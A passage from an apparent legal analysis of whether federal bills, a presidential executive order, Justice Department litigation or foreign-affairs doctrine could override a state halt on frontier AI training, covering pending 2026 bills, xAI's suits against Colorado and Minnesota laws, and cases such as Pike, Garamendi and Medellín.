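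A power to block releases would be a poor substitute for a state halt on training, since a company could still train a model and use it internally. It is unclear whether the Senate draft would have stopped states from regulating what companies do before release, because nobody had published its text. In the same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and by October the Thune and Klobuchar bill still seemed far from a deal (Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

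### The bills pending in December 2026

None of the three bills under discussion in early December would preempt stronger state laws. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Each bill would create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to have advanced models evaluated and to block dangerous ones.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is less demanding and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who co-led the original version, has not formally joined the new one.

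The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, comes closest to controlling frontier training. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI safety body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or the inputs used to develop them, such as computing power. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt models, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

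A federal regulator with those powers could limit the San Francisco company's training run in Texas, which California probably cannot do. The regulator would not face the objection that it was governing another state's territory.

A clause that leaves stronger state laws in place normally means only that the new federal act does not displace them, not that Congress has authorised them to burden interstate commerce. New Hampshire relied on such a clause when it tried to keep its cheap hydroelectric power in the state, and lost. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act as drafted, California could keep a halt on training, but a developer could still challenge the halt for discrimination, for its burden on interstate commerce under *Pike* or for its reach into other states. To remove those challenges, Congress would have to add a sentence saying that states may restrict frontier training even if doing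 so burdens interstate commerce.

Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, which makes a law that only preempts state rules less likely. But Trump could veto a bill he disliked, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In September he promised that his administration would "not in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth, Lau and colleagues reported.

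### What the president ordered

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome. In it he called for a "minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI" and told the Attorney General to create the AI Litigation Task Force. According to BakerHostetler's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*, an internal Justice Department memorandum of January 2026 listed several grounds on which the Task Force could sue, including undue interference with interstate commerce and conflict with existing federal statutes or regulations.

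The order did not invalidate any state law. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* lists the steps needed to block one: the Commerce Department identifies the law and refers it to the Task Force, the Justice Department goes to court, and a judge grants an injunction. Until then, companies must keep obeying the state law. Commerce was supposed to publish its list of onerous laws by 11 March 2026, but had not done so when the Justice Department joined its first case in April, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

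Trump told agencies to explore withholding discretionary grants from states with laws he opposed. Congress can attach conditions to federal money, as it did when it withheld some highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. The president cannot add conditions that Congress never authorised, as the Harvard Law Review essay on executive preemption argues. Even a lawful threat to withhold money only gives a state a reason to change its policy, and does not make the policy unconstitutional.

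A federal agency can preempt state law through a regulation, but only within the authority Congress has given it. When the Federal Communications Commission stopped regulating how broadband providers treat internet traffic, it also tried to bar states from doing so. A federal appeals court ruled in *Mozilla Corp. v. FCC* (2019) that an agency without power to regulate a subject cannot bar states from regulating it. Congress has not clearly given any agency power over frontier AI training, so a federal regulation blocking state limits on that training would face the same objection.

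The White House can also lobby against state bills. Early in 2026 it said it was "categorically opposed" to a Utah Republican's AI transparency bill, its first such intervention since the order, according to Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill*. Such pressure probably works better on Republican legislators than on Californian Democrats. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that by June, six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

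### The Justice Department's cases so far

The department appears to have taken part in only two lawsuits against state AI laws by early December 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI filed both.

On 9 April 2026 xAI sued to block Colorado's SB24-205, which required developers and users of some AI systems to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April. This was apparently the federal government's first attempt since the executive order to invalidate a state AI law, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. The department argued that the law violated the Equal Protection Clause because it made companies prevent unintended differences in how their products affected people of different races and sexes, but exempted some forms of discrimination meant to increase diversity. According to Jenner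 & Block, the department's complaint did not mention the law's effects on other states. Colorado had repealed the law by July, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

On 27 July 2026, xAI sued over Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which adds realistic nudity to pictures of people. The penalty was $500,000 for each violation. In August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its views without becoming a party. The department cited the December order, argued that Minnesota protected more parts of the body than federal law does, and warned states against "excessive measures" that harm national and economic security, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

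On 4 September the judge refused to block the Minnesota law. xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed it, which suggested that the harm was not urgent. The judge did not discuss whether the law was constitutional. xAI appealed the same day. Its complaint listed only a First Amendment claim, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, so the appeal should not produce a commerce clause ruling.

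No court appears to have ruled on a commerce clause claim against a state AI law. The department does not seem to have made such a claim in either case, although the order and the January memorandum both mention interstate commerce. This may have more to do with what the laws regulate than with any loss of confidence in the theory. Colorado and Minnesota were regulating what AI systems do to people, which is easier to challenge on equality and speech grounds. A commerce clause suit would be much better suited to a halt on frontier training.

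In November the Justice Department created another AI task force, which coordinates the department's civil and criminal enforcement against AI misuse (Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). It appears to be separate from the one that challenges state laws.

### May the executive use the doctrine without a statute?

The Harvard Law Review essay argues that the president is trying to get through litigation what Congress has refused to enact. The Justice Department must base any enforcement action on a statute and stay within the authority that statute gives. In the essay's view, the administration treats mere differences among state AI laws as a constitutional injury, and so turns a rule that judges apply case by case into a general means of attacking regulation. Congress decides when the country needs one rule, and the executive should not impose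 one if Congress hasn't acted.

The administration's lawyers have a fairly good argument even without a statute, because the dormant commerce clause applies where Congress has not legislated. They would be asking a judge to enforce the Constitution, and the judge could refuse. In *In re Debs* (1895), the Supreme Court let the federal government seek an injunction against a rail strike that was obstructing interstate commerce and the mail, although no statute expressly authorised the suit. An AI company could bring the same claim, but the government has a practical advantage because a state's immunity from private lawsuits does not protect it from suits by the United States.

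*Debs* does not fully settle when the United States may sue a state over an unconstitutional law, because it concerned strikers and not a state legislature. In 2021 the justices agreed to consider that question in a dispute about abortion in Texas, but then dismissed the case without answering it. California would probably object to a federal suit on this ground. Winning on that objection would make little practical difference, because a developer could continue the challenge.

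The essay is more convincing about how much weight the president's views deserve. The government may ask a court to apply *Pike*, but an executive order is not evidence that a training ban imposes a large burden. It also does not create the kind of national policy Stone found in *Parker*, which came from acts of Congress and the programs run under them. A judge should apply the same test whether the plaintiff is xAI or the Attorney General.

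### Training for the federal government

The president's one stronger option is to have the training done for the federal government. States generally may not control federal operations, even those that contractors carry out. California banned private immigration detention centres, but in *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022) an enlarged panel of the Ninth Circuit held that the ban probably could not apply to a company running them for the federal government, because it would override federal decisions about detention.

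If the Defense Department hired the San Francisco company to train a model for military use, California would have trouble stopping that run, even if the chips were in California. The administration would need a real federal project funded by Congress. A token contract should not protect the company's commercial runs.

### The foreign affairs argument

A state law can also fail because it interferes with the president's conduct of foreign policy. A 1999 California law required insurers doing business in the state to disclose policies they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. The law was meant to help Holocaust survivors and their families collect unpaid claims. President Clinton had meanwhile negotiated an agreement in which Germany and its companies would pay for a compensation fund, and the United States would try to persuade state governments to leave the claims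 to that fund.

In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down California's law by five votes to four. Although the agreement did not expressly preempt state law, Justice David Souter wrote for the majority that California was using threats where the president had chosen persuasion, which weakened the president's position in dealing with other governments.

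The administration could adapt this reasoning to AI by arguing that if California had already stopped the leading American developers, the president would have less to offer China in negotiations over mutual limits on frontier training. That argument would be serious if the two countries had signed an agreement that a state halt would disrupt.

The president's case for overriding state law is much weaker without an agreement with a foreign government. The December order refers to global competition and American "AI dominance", but a desire to stay ahead of China is not such an agreement. Neither is the accord that AI executives signed with Trump in September 2026, which was a voluntary arrangement with companies. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court refused to let President Bush override Texas's criminal procedure with a memorandum, even to comply with a ruling of the International Court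 of Justice. Chief Justice Roberts described *Garamendi* as one of a narrow set of cases about settling claims with foreign governments, where Congress had long accepted the president's role.

The first Trump administration challenged California on foreign affairs grounds for linking its market in greenhouse gas permits with Quebec's. The Justice Department said the link undermined the president's decision to leave the Paris climate agreement and seek a better deal. A federal trial judge in Sacramento ruled for California in 2020, finding no clear conflict with a definite foreign policy. California had made an agreement with a Canadian province, whereas a halt on AI training inside the state would involve no foreign government. An order that reached a computing cluster in Norway would involve one.
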